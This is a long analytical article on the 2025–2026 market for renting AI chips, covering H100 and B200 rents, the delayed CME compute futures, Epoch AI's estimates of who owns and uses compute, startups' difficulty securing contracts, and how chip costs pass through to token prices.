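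Prices vary even more between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s on offer in July for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and as much as $12.29 on hyperscalers' on-demand lists. Google listed a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 each. Part of the gap reflects differences in what sellers provide. Hyperscalers offer the chip alongside storage, databases and security services, and many customers already keep their data there. The cheapest marketplace offer may be a single card without the fast network that training needs. But large customers with committed-spend discounts pay less than the list price, so it overstates how much more hyperscalers cost them. It is closer to what a small company without a discount would pay.

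Neoclouds seem to have done most of the price-cutting in the 2025 glut. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the hourly price of renting a B200 fell from $3.20 in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, while the hyperscalers avoided steep discounts on their older chips. A startup that kept its data with a hyperscaler would have had to pay to move that data to get the cheaper rents elsewhere.

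The length of the commitment affects the price at least as much as the seller does. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared AI data centres' annual revenue per megawatt under different contracts. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the data centres held only GB300s, the short contracts would work out at about $9.50 per chip per hour and the five-year ones at $2.30 to $4.45.

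Sellers accept less on a long contract because it guarantees their income and lets them borrow against it. Some of the long contracts may also date from a time when rents were lower. Sellers may also expect the shortage to ease, in which case the low five-year price partly reflects that forecast. Whatever the reasons, a startup that needs chips this quarter can pay two to four times as much for similar hardware as a developer that signs for five years.

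### The futures that did not start on time

A futures market would give everyone a public price for compute and a way to insure against changes in it. In *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Dina (2026) reported that CME Group, which runs the largest futures exchange in the United States, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from that date. The contracts would settle against indices from Silicon Data, a startup. When it launched its daily H100 index, Silicon Data (2025) said that the index used 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences in configuration.

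A startup that expects to need chips in six months could buy a future at, say, $2.50 an hour. If the index stood at $3 by then, the startup would receive 50 cents an hour to put towards the higher rent. Lenders that have accepted chips as collateral could also use futures to protect themselves against a fall in prices. The contract pays cash, though, so it would not guarantee the startup any chips in a month when every provider was full.

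Trading did not begin in October. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported in September that CME would not get approval in time from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator. According to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues. It is unclear whether the CFTC has since approved them. Its main worry is that companies negotiate most GPU rents privately, so there is no deep public market to take a price from, and a large provider or buyer might be able to move the index. The existing indices disagree with each other, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

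### Why rents rose while the stock of chips was tripling

SemiAnalysis gives the most weight to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in a single quarter, largely because of the popularity of coding agents, which use far more tokens than a chat does and often run several at a time. Image and video generators and businesses running open-weight models also added to demand. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so rents would have to rise a lot before customers cut back. That estimate relies heavily on enthusiastic users, including SemiAnalysis itself.

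Tunguz links the jumps in B200 prices to new models, finding that every major release since September 2025 came just before or at the same time as a price jump. But developers release models so often that some releases would have come near a jump by chance.

Supply was also constrained, most of all by memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by much more than the extra cost of the memory. Some projects no longer looked profitable at those prices, so operators delayed or dropped them, and chips that would have reached the rental market did not. Capacity on TSMC's N3 manufacturing process was also tight. SemiAnalysis adds that rising rents led to further increases, because neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before it became more expensive.

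Chips also need data centres to run in. Data-centre space and gas turbines became scarcer and more expensive over the same months. Data-centre builders often buy turbines because a connection to the public grid can take years. Local opposition is a newer constraint. By CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in November 2026 and sided against the data centres nearly every time. Those votes came too late to explain the rise in rents that spring, but they could slow future construction. Phillips also expects rising borrowing costs to make new capacity more expensive.

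The threefold growth in the stock also overstates how much compute came up for rent. Owners used part of it themselves, and frontier developers had booked much of the rest before it was built. When their new clusters arrived, many developers also renewed the leases on their old H100s, so those chips didn't go to smaller customers. The number of chips available to new customers may have shrunk in early 2026, even as the world's total grew.

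### What rents would have been without the new chips

Rents for compute rose during the building boom, but demand was also growing, and rents might have risen further without the new chips. The rise therefore does not show that adding chips fails to lower rents. Economists call this an identification problem. The data contain one price for each month, which reflects both supply and demand, and many combinations of the two could have produced it.

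The one-year H100 price rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in the five months to March 2026, and a rough calculation suggests it would have risen further without new chips. If the world's stock was tripling each year, it grew by a factor of about 1.58 over those months. If customers also want 1% less compute for every 1% rise in its price, March's price without the new chips would have been 1.58 times as high, or about $3.70. In general, the multiplier is the factor by which supply grew raised to the power 1/*e*, where *e* is the percentage by which customers cut back when the price rises by 1%. The price without the new chips would have been about $2.95 if *e* is 2, and nearly $5.90 if *e* is one half, as the talk of five- to tenfold returns might suggest.

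The formula assumes that more supply lowers the price and estimates only how much. It treats an H100 and a newer chip with the same peak speed as interchangeable, and it treats all new capacity as available to rent, though not all of it was. Still, it shows that when demand responds strongly to price, extra supply lowers the price only a little but greatly increases use, which matters for access. With *e* at 2, tripling the stock would cut the price by about 42% if nothing else changed. With *e* at one half, it would cut the price by almost 90%.

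A more serious difficulty is that the new chips may have created some of the demand, as OpenAI's flywheel argument implies. The coding agents that filled the H100s in early 2026 were trained on earlier waves of new hardware. Without the build-out there would have been fewer chips but perhaps also fewer customers, so rents might have been no higher. The calculation can't capture this because it holds demand fixed. The effect of the whole build-out since 2023 on rents is therefore harder to reason about than the effect of a particular data centre this year.

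Prices also affect supply. Providers order more chips when rents are high or when they expect demand to grow, so large deliveries tend to coincide with strong demand. Someone comparing monthly chip deliveries with rents could see both rise together and wrongly conclude that more chips make compute more expensive.

The best test would be a change in supply unrelated to demand, such as a fire at a memory factory. The memory shortage of 2026 raised costs, held back servers and preceded much of the rise in rents, but it is not such a test because demand for AI was itself driving up the price of memory. An earthquake that closed part of TSMC for a few months would be better evidence, as long as it did not also frighten customers into ordering early.

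The fall in rents during 2024 and 2025 is the best available evidence that more supply lowers them. Demand was also growing then, so weak demand can't easily explain the fall. SemiAnalysis describes operators with much larger inventories of chips competing hard on price to keep them in use, partly because they feared that the next generation would make their chips less valuable. Some of the fall therefore came from ageing, which lowers a chip's rent as better ones approach. Ageing alone can't explain the changes in rent, though, because renting an H100 cost 38% more in March 2026 than in October 2025.

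Much of the discount customers got in 2025 also came at the providers' expense. A firm that paid a high price for chips in 2023 and rented them out for $1.70 two years later had little prospect of a good return. Providers can keep renting out chips they already own at that price for a while, since the alternative is leaving them idle, but they won't order new chips at those rents. Rents can stay low for long only if the cost of supplying compute also falls, and in early 2026 it was rising because of memory costs.

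The glut most helped customers who wanted chips without a long commitment. The composite index, which mixes short-term and contract prices, fell from more than twice the one-year price in late 2023 to about 1.7 times that price in October 2025. The same customers lost the most when the glut ended. By February 2026, firms with existing one-year contracts still had their chips at the agreed price, while firms that had relied on hourly rentals could not find any.

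## Who gets the new compute

In the shortage of early 2026, the customers who had chips were largely those who had signed contracts months or years earlier, and the next chips went to customers who could make large commitments. So even if more supply lowers rental prices, newcomers may not be able to rent chips. Their access depends on who owns the chips, who has already booked them and what terms are left for everyone else.

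### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI first uses company accounts and analysts' figures to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. It then divides them among buyers, using designers' statements about their customers and press reports of large purchases. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median.

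Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so the chips OpenAI uses in Microsoft's data centres count as Microsoft's. Its figure for Chinese companies leaves out chips smuggled into China. The figures may also include chips as soon as they reach a server maker, some time before their final owner can switch them on.

Other owners more than doubled their holdings between early 2024 and the end of 2025, even though their share of the total fell from 37% to 29%. At the end of 2025 they held 5.8 million of about 20 million H100e. In early 2024 they held at most 2.5 million, because the total was then smaller than the roughly 6.7 million that existed at the end of that year. But these other owners include CoreWeave, SpaceX and large Chinese companies, so the growth is only partly good news for small firms.

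### Use

A company can rent out all the chips it owns, so Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the leading developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines this as the capacity a developer uses for research, development and inference, whether it owns or rents the chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, published in September 2026. SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026.

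| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips using the chips' specifications and assumptions about how many of each generation OpenAI had. It also checked the result against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e that year, $16 billion works out at roughly $1.70 to $2 per H100e per hour, depending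 on when the growth came. That is close to the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at the time, so the two methods agree fairly well.

The other estimates rest on less direct evidence. Epoch AI based its Anthropic estimate partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, which outsiders have studied closely. The top of Google DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and outsiders can only guess how much of it goes to the lab. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the uncertainty of these estimates.

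The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that these developers together probably used less than half of the world's running compute, which suggests that a few laboratories do not absorb everything the industry builds. That conclusion depends on how quickly owners install their chips. The five developers used 38% of the compute running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. CoreWeave reported in 2025 that its installation time had fallen from about three months to a few weeks, which favours the lower share. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic that the hyperscalers run for their own cloud customers would add perhaps another 5% of the world total.

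Not all of the remaining compute is open to newcomers. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that their frontier laboratories use about half of that. The two companies use much of the other half to choose the ads and posts people see on their own services, and some of Google's goes to cloud customers. Elsewhere, smaller developers train language models, companies run open-weight models, and others use AI chips for video, biology or robotics. Epoch AI does not estimate how much each of these groups uses, so nobody has a good figure for small firms' share.

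### If the leaders keep growing faster

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculated what would happen if that difference lasted. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The table starts with a world total of 100 units.

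| Year | Two leaders | World total | Leaders' share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 220 |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 580 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 1,420 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 2,980 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 3,820 |

The last column, which matters most for newcomers, shows that everyone else's compute grows 48-fold in five years even as the leaders take over most of the market. A firm with a fixed task would find compute increasingly plentiful, at least until the end of that period. But everyone else's compute nearly triples in the first year and grows by only 28% in the fifth. If their demand is still rising quickly by then, they would face a severe shortage even though total compute would be 243 times its starting level.

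In the sixth year of this illustration, the leaders would need more compute than exists. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and says the data are too few to establish trends. It expects the leaders will have to slow down within a few years unless the industry builds much faster. OpenAI's internal forecast of at least 10 gigawatts in 2027 already implies that its power capacity will grow somewhat more slowly than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year.

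There is enough money for several more years of fast growth in compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts compute commitments at $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected the largest two or three developers to each have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Together they would have about half, which would still leave a large share for others.

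### How a new data centre fills up

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract. Short-term rentals run from an hour to three months, mid-term contracts from three months to about three years, and long-term offtake contracts for four or five years. An offtake contract is an agreement to take a large block of compute, often before it exists. The longest contracts come first because of how neoclouds pay for new sites.

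Suppose a neocloud has found a site with enough power for 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It must borrow to buy them, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent, so it looks for a tenant before it orders anything. The tenant is usually a frontier developer, which rents all the chips for five years and in return gets a say in the design of the network and storage. The neocloud shows the contract to its lenders and arranges a loan of about the same length, which protects both the neocloud and the lenders if rents fall. It then buys the chips, all of which are rented before the site opens.

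When lenders doubt that a developer will still be able to pay in year four, a hyperscaler may sign the contract with the neocloud and resell the compute to the developer. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its customer now has an excellent credit rating, and the hyperscaler earns a margin without building a data centre. SemiAnalysis describes this as good for everyone involved, and it is, but the developer now rents its compute from a company it may compete with.

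Startups and smaller developers mostly rent compute on one- to three-year contracts. In early 2026 frontier developers were also renting on these terms, in addition to holding long contracts and renewing old leases. Some H100 renewals run to 2028. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. It also found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September.

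Short-term customers get what remains, although a few providers specialise in short rentals. Runpod, which rents chips by the hour, said that other providers had started making short contracts interruptible and reserving blocks of capacity for customers who commit to a minimum spend. Runpod benefits when its rivals look inflexible, but SemiAnalysis also reports that sellers could now insist on longer contracts and larger advance payments.

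Advance payments are a particular problem for young companies. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera sells insurance against unused cloud commitments, said in an interview that getting Nvidia's B300 chips takes a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid upfront (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Khanna has an interest in making commitments sound risky, but *硅谷AI现状*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also reports advance payments of up to 30%, and that some cloud companies ask startups to find a guarantor.

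In April 2026, one startup agreed to pay $3.70 an hour per Blackwell chip. At that price, 256 chips for two years cost $16.6 million, and a deposit of 25% to 30% comes to between $4.1 million and $5 million, due before the startup has run anything. An established company can pay the deposit from its revenue, but a startup has to sell shares, so its founders give up part of their company to get a place in the queue. The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* describes startups raising money for this purpose, including the maker of the AI assistant Instinct, which was in talks to raise $1 billion.

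The long commitment is also a risk. A startup that books too little compute may have to turn customers away, and one that books too much may run out of money paying for idle chips. Large firms face the same choice, but they can move spare chips to another product. Small firms have resorted to subletting theirs.

### Investment in exchange for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic were once startups that could not have paid for the compute they needed, so they got it by giving cloud companies a stake in their success. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American competition authorities, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received equity and certain rights to share in revenue, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment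 on their investor's cloud.

This arrangement lets a cloud company buy shares in a developer for less than an ordinary investor would pay. Suppose it invests $1 billion, and the developer promises to spend $800 million of that on the company's cloud. If providing the compute costs the cloud company $500 million, it makes $300 million on the rent, so it has paid a net $700 million for shares worth $1 billion. It can therefore outbid other investors and still do better than they would. The developer gets capital and chips in one deal, often with a discount and priority over other customers.

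Developers lose independence in these partnerships. The AI Now Institute, citing the FTC report, argues that Microsoft could recover its investment in OpenAI through this circular spending. The institute says that under the terms in force in early 2025, Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a 20% share of its revenue, and OpenAI's API ran only on Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, give cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with, and make it harder for other developers to get compute.

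The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ties to particular clouds have loosened as the companies have grown. By May 2026, customers could also buy OpenAI's models through Amazon, and Anthropic had added CoreWeave as a supplier. But the companies' growth supports the FTC staff's concern about everyone else, since Epoch AI considers the two developers the most likely cause of the shortage that pushed up rental prices for compute in early 2026.

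Such a partnership is a very good way for a newcomer to get access to the new capacity. But the hyperscaler picks only a few newcomers, and each deal commits more of its capacity to a firm in which it owns shares. Another startup offering the same rent is a less valuable customer, because the hyperscaler gains nothing beyond the rent if that startup succeeds.

### Startups, inference providers and universities in 2026

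In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and their bigger customers. The startups it found struggling included some backed by well-known venture capital firms. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the report, *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), Microsoft sorts its cloud customers into three tiers. The roughly 1,000 that spend the most get priority, the second tier still get a Microsoft sales representative, and the smallest companies deal with distributors. Microsoft told its staff that customers should expect long waits until at least the end of the year.

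Microsoft also began to require anyone who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for at least a year, which costs about $32 million at $3.70 per chip per hour. Customers who paid by the hour could lose access if their chips were idle for even a few hours, and this rule also applied to startups using free credits from Microsoft's support programme. The rule makes sense in a shortage, when other customers could use the idle chips. But small teams often run an experiment and then spend a few days studying the results, so the rule is much easier for large customers to satisfy.

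Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models, had raised $83 million. In late 2025 several cloud companies competed for its business, and it rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each. When it wanted more chips in the spring to train new models, some sales representatives stopped answering, and others asked for three-year contracts at much higher prices. Krea eventually signed a one-year contract at $3.70 an hour per chip, 32% more than before. Microsoft's minimum contract would have taken nearly two fifths of the $83 million.

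Krea got its chips, and the higher price was in line with the general rise in rents. It is harder to measure how many startups got none. Lightning AI, a provider with about 40,000 GPUs, said that some 40 customers were waiting for about 400,000 more. That figure probably exaggerates the shortage, since customers who cannot find chips tend to ask several providers at once. Digital Today reports that many startups' two- and three-year contracts were expiring during the shortage. Providers could then raise the price or give the chips to someone else. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says CoreWeave was asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts, when one year had previously been enough.

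Some startups bought hardware instead. Collide, which makes AI agents for the oil and gas industry, considered spending about $500,000 on GPUs and renting space for them in someone else's data centre. At the H100's launch price, that would buy around 15 chips, enough to run or adapt open-weight models but far too few to train a large one. Its founder expected to save money over several years and thought the greatest risk was having no compute at a critical moment.

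Inference providers rent GPUs from the clouds, run models on them and sell the tokens, and many had grown without owning any chips. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, they were finding it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and some had begun buying their own chips. Firms that adapt open-weight models often depend on these providers, so a shortage at a provider can also affect customers who have never tried to rent a GPU.

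Some startups got help from their investors. The venture capital firm General Catalyst considered pooling GPUs for the companies it had backed or negotiating with the clouds for them, much as other firms had done in the shortage of early 2023. Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, set up a cluster for its startups in July. Pooling lets startups jointly sign a contract that none of them could sign alone. But a founder's access to compute then depends partly on the choice of investor, and founders without one have to find compute on their own.

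These reports are about companies. A university research group would find the same terms harder to meet, because it usually pays from fixed grants and has no investors to fund a deposit. Renting 64 H100s for a year at March's price of $2.35 would cost a group about $1.3 million, if it could find a provider with that many available. Many academics therefore rely on their universities' own machines or on publicly funded ones.

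Large companies ran short of compute too. Fortune (2026) reported that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, spent much of his time trying to get more GPUs for his own staff. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free compute for other products. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher at Google, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and then left for OpenAI. These examples count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which incumbents have all the compute they want. But a Google team whose allocation is cut still works for a company with millions of H100e, whereas a startup that can't get enough compute may have to close.

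### Neoclouds and rivals as landlords

The best evidence that newcomers can get compute is that some of them now own it. CoreWeave began as a small company and is now one of the largest AI clouds. Burch and Margulies (2026), writing for an investment research group, describe many much smaller neoclouds entering the market in 2026, including the shoe company Allbirds and a whiskey importer, but note that hyperscalers and established neoclouds still supply most of the compute. So many new entrants would be hard to explain if a few incumbents controlled access to Nvidia's chips.

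Nvidia has good reasons to help new AI clouds. The hyperscalers are its biggest customers, but several are designing chips to replace its own, and new clouds that depend on Nvidia's hardware give it other buyers. An executive at Lambda, one of those clouds, told The Information that Nvidia also wants to work with the next OpenAI or Anthropic. By October 2026, according to Parekh, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default. It had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. This support has let companies build data centres that lenders would not have financed otherwise.

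More cloud providers do not automatically mean more compute for small customers. CoreWeave is the best-known challenger to the hyperscalers, but one of them, Microsoft, accounted for 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave's annual report also lists Microsoft as a competitor. The largest customer's share fell to 40% in the first half of 2026, which is an improvement. But the new customers include frontier developers, and the five-year contracts that let a neocloud borrow are the hardest for a startup to sign.

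A few medium-sized developers have signed large compute contracts. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports a five-year agreement between a small, little-known neocloud and Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses. The price works out to $12,000 an hour, enough to rent 4,000 chips at $3 an hour each. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI but still got a large dedicated cluster. The robot maker Figure signed a $3.5 billion contract with another neocloud, Nscale. Newcomers with hundreds of millions of dollars can evidently get compute during a shortage.

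Not every startup considered supply its main difficulty. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building AI agents, rents compute from CoreWeave. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, reports that the company gave more weight to fast responses, openness and the ability to add chips for short periods than to chip supply. But it already had a supplier, and wanting to add chips for short periods is itself a concern about getting chips when it needs them.

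Neoclouds also depend on lenders, who became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. A neocloud borrowing at such rates will want tenants who are certain to pay, which favours large customers. If some neoclouds fail, their chips will probably keep running under new owners, possibly at lower rents, but hyperscalers have the most cash to buy them.

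Rival developers have begun renting compute to each other. In early 2026, demand for Anthropic's models exceeded its capacity, so it made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres, and part of a second. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 H100e, almost half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that the deal could cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Google also agreed to rent compute from SpaceXAI. Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic's chief executive had asked Meta for capacity, and that Meta refused.

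These deals are evidence against the fear that owners will refuse to rent compute to competitors at any price. SpaceX rented out chips its own developer could have used, because renting them out paid better. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks the shortage, SpaceX's plan to go public and its skill at building data centres all played a part. Owners who need cash or have spare chips will apparently rent to almost anyone who can pay, and the more owners there are, the more often one of them will be in that position.

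SpaceX, one of the five largest users of chips, leased these to two of the others, Anthropic and Google. A startup could not have bid for them in a single block worth billions of dollars a year. SpaceX could have divided the site among hundreds of smaller customers, as Runpod and Lambda do with theirs, but it would have needed a sales team, more support staff and months to fill it. The arrangement is also less secure for Anthropic than an ordinary offtake contract, because SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can end on ninety days' notice after an initial period, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic has other suppliers and could probably absorb the loss, while a startup with a single supplier would have ninety days to find 1,000 chips and would have to join the queue for them again.

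## Whether cheaper compute makes AI services cheaper

Most people and companies that use AI don't rent chips. They buy tokens or a subscription from a firm that has paid for the compute, so they gain from cheaper compute only if that firm lowers its prices. Token prices do not always follow chip rents. During 2026, the rent on an H100 rose while the price of tokens fell steeply, so something other than chip rents must have lowered token prices.

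### Pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a change in a seller's cost that shows up in the price buyers pay. If serving a million tokens costs $1 less and the seller cuts its price by 60 cents, pass-through is 60%. In textbook models it depends mostly on how many rivals the seller has and how customers respond to a lower price.

In the simplest case, demand is a straight line. Nobody buys at a price of *a* or more, and each dollar below *a* brings in the same number of extra purchases. Serving one more unit costs *c*. A monopolist that lowers its price gains customers but earns less from each existing one, and its profit is highest at (*a* + *c*)/2, halfway between *c* and *a*. If *c* falls by $1, that price falls by 50 cents, so the monopolist passes on half of the saving.

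Suppose that *n* identical sellers each choose how much to sell, taking their rivals' sales as given. A seller that sells more lowers the price for everyone but bears only part of that loss, so the group sells more than a monopolist would. The price is P = (*a* + *nc*)/(*n* + 1), and pass-through is *n*/(*n* + 1). Under perfect competition, where no seller is big enough to affect the price, the price equals the cost and customers get the whole saving. In the table, *a* is $10 and *c* falls from $2 to $1.

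| Sellers | Price when *c* is $2 | Price when *c* is $1 | Fall in price | Margin per unit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $6.00 | $5.50 | $0.50 | $4.00, $4.50 |
| Two | $4.67 | $4.00 | $0.67 | $2.67, $3.00 |
| Nine | $2.80 | $1.90 | $0.90 | $0.80, $0.90 |
| Perfect competition | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | none |

Halving the cost lowers the price by only 8% under a monopoly, but by 32% with nine sellers. New rivals can lower prices more than the cost saving does. At a cost of $1, going from two sellers to nine lowers the price from $4.00 to $1.90. Cheaper compute would therefore help customers most if it also let new firms start selling tokens, which depends on whether those firms can get chips.

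In this formula, *c* covers only the compute that answers requests. Training is a sunk cost by the time a developer sets its price, so cheaper training changes the price only if it brings in new sellers. The effect of a saving also depends on how many sellers get it. If only one seller becomes $1 cheaper to run, the price falls by 33 cents in a market of two sellers and by 10 cents in a market of nine. A fall in chip rents, which lowers costs across the industry, should therefore reach customers more fully than one developer's improvement to its own software.

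The result that a monopolist passes on half of a cost saving assumes a straight-line demand curve. If customers instead always buy about 2% more when the price falls by 1%, a monopolist charges twice its cost, and a $1 saving lowers its price by $2. Nobody has measured the shape of demand for AI well enough to say which case is closer, so the formula is a better guide to the effect of adding rivals than to the exact size of a price cut.

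### When every chip is busy

The formula also assumes that sellers can serve the extra customers a lower price attracts. In early 2026 many could not. Take the same demand curve, in which customers buy one more unit for every dollar the price falls below $10, and suppose that all the sellers' chips together can serve four units. At $6, customers want four. If cheaper electricity then lowers the cost of serving a unit from $2 to $1, sellers still can't serve more customers, so none of them gains by cutting the price. The price stays at $6 and the margin rises from $4 to $5, so pass-through is zero however many sellers there are.

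Better software can lower prices because it increases capacity as well as cutting costs. If it gets 15% more tokens out of the same chips, sellers can serve 4.6 units, and the price has to fall to $5.40 for them to sell everything. New chips also add capacity, so during a shortage the build-out can make AI services cheaper even when it does not reduce any single seller's compute costs. Sellers that rent their chips may not keep the extra margin, since the chips' owners can raise the rent when the lease ends.

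Some sellers ration their service while keeping list prices the same. The programmer Willison (2026), who tracks model prices on his blog, reported in April that GitHub had tightened usage limits on Copilot, its coding assistant, and paused new subscriptions for individuals. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5, then its best generally available model, from its subscriptions because it was unsure it had enough capacity. It dropped the plan in July, and Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced it to. Tighter limits raise the price per answer for subscribers who reach them, although no price index would show the increase.

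### The price of a given ability

The fullest public evidence on token prices comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025). It uses prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models, and records of how firms used models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a revised version in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 that uses only the OpenRouter data. Tadelis and Peng work at Microsoft, and Fradkin works at Amazon as well as Boston University. Both companies sell compute and AI models, though the economists write that their views are their own, and OpenRouter's prices are public.

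Demirer and colleagues scored each model on an index that combines eight benchmarks, then found the cheapest model at each score over time. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks. The journal version of their paper, quoted in asator's German blog post *KI ist anders*, concludes that AI became a thousand times cheaper far faster than internet traffic, gene sequencing or computer storage did. An earlier estimate for a weaker model comes from Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. It found that the cost of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or more than 280-fold.

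A thousandfold fall in price probably overstates what many customers gained. The cheapest model with a given score may be worse at a particular job, especially if its developer trained it with the benchmarks in mind. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens they use.

Customers paid about the same average price throughout 2025, roughly $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As cheap models improved, firms moved to better ones, and the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December. The data do not include discounts for text that a model has already processed, so the actual price per token may have fallen a little. Still, most of the gain came as better quality rather than lower prices. A company that only wants the hospital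 letters summarised as well as last year can pay a small fraction of last year's price, while one that has to match its rivals' software pays about as much as before.

Open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score. Any firm with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, and more than 20 providers sold some of them, whereas a closed model's developer decides who may sell it. Much as the theory predicts, sellers changed the price on 10.5% of open-weight usage in an average week, but on only 0.9% of closed usage. Most closed models stayed at their launch price until customers switched to other models, even where a second cloud also sold them.

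Open-weight models cost a tenth as much as closed ones. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% to 45% by August 2025 but was back at 25% in December. If customers saw the two as equivalent, nearly all of them would buy the cheaper one. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy and support. Either reason would give closed developers some freedom to keep the savings from cheaper compute instead of cutting prices.

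Customers' habits also give developers some freedom over prices. The Azure records, which only the working paper uses, show that just over half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model, and the working paper suggests they were trying out the rest. Azure's customers had less choice, though, because it then sold few closed models besides OpenAI's. On OpenRouter, none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February. Customers apparently stay with one model until a better one arrives, so a developer can hold the price of its current model steady but has to compete for customers when it releases its next one.

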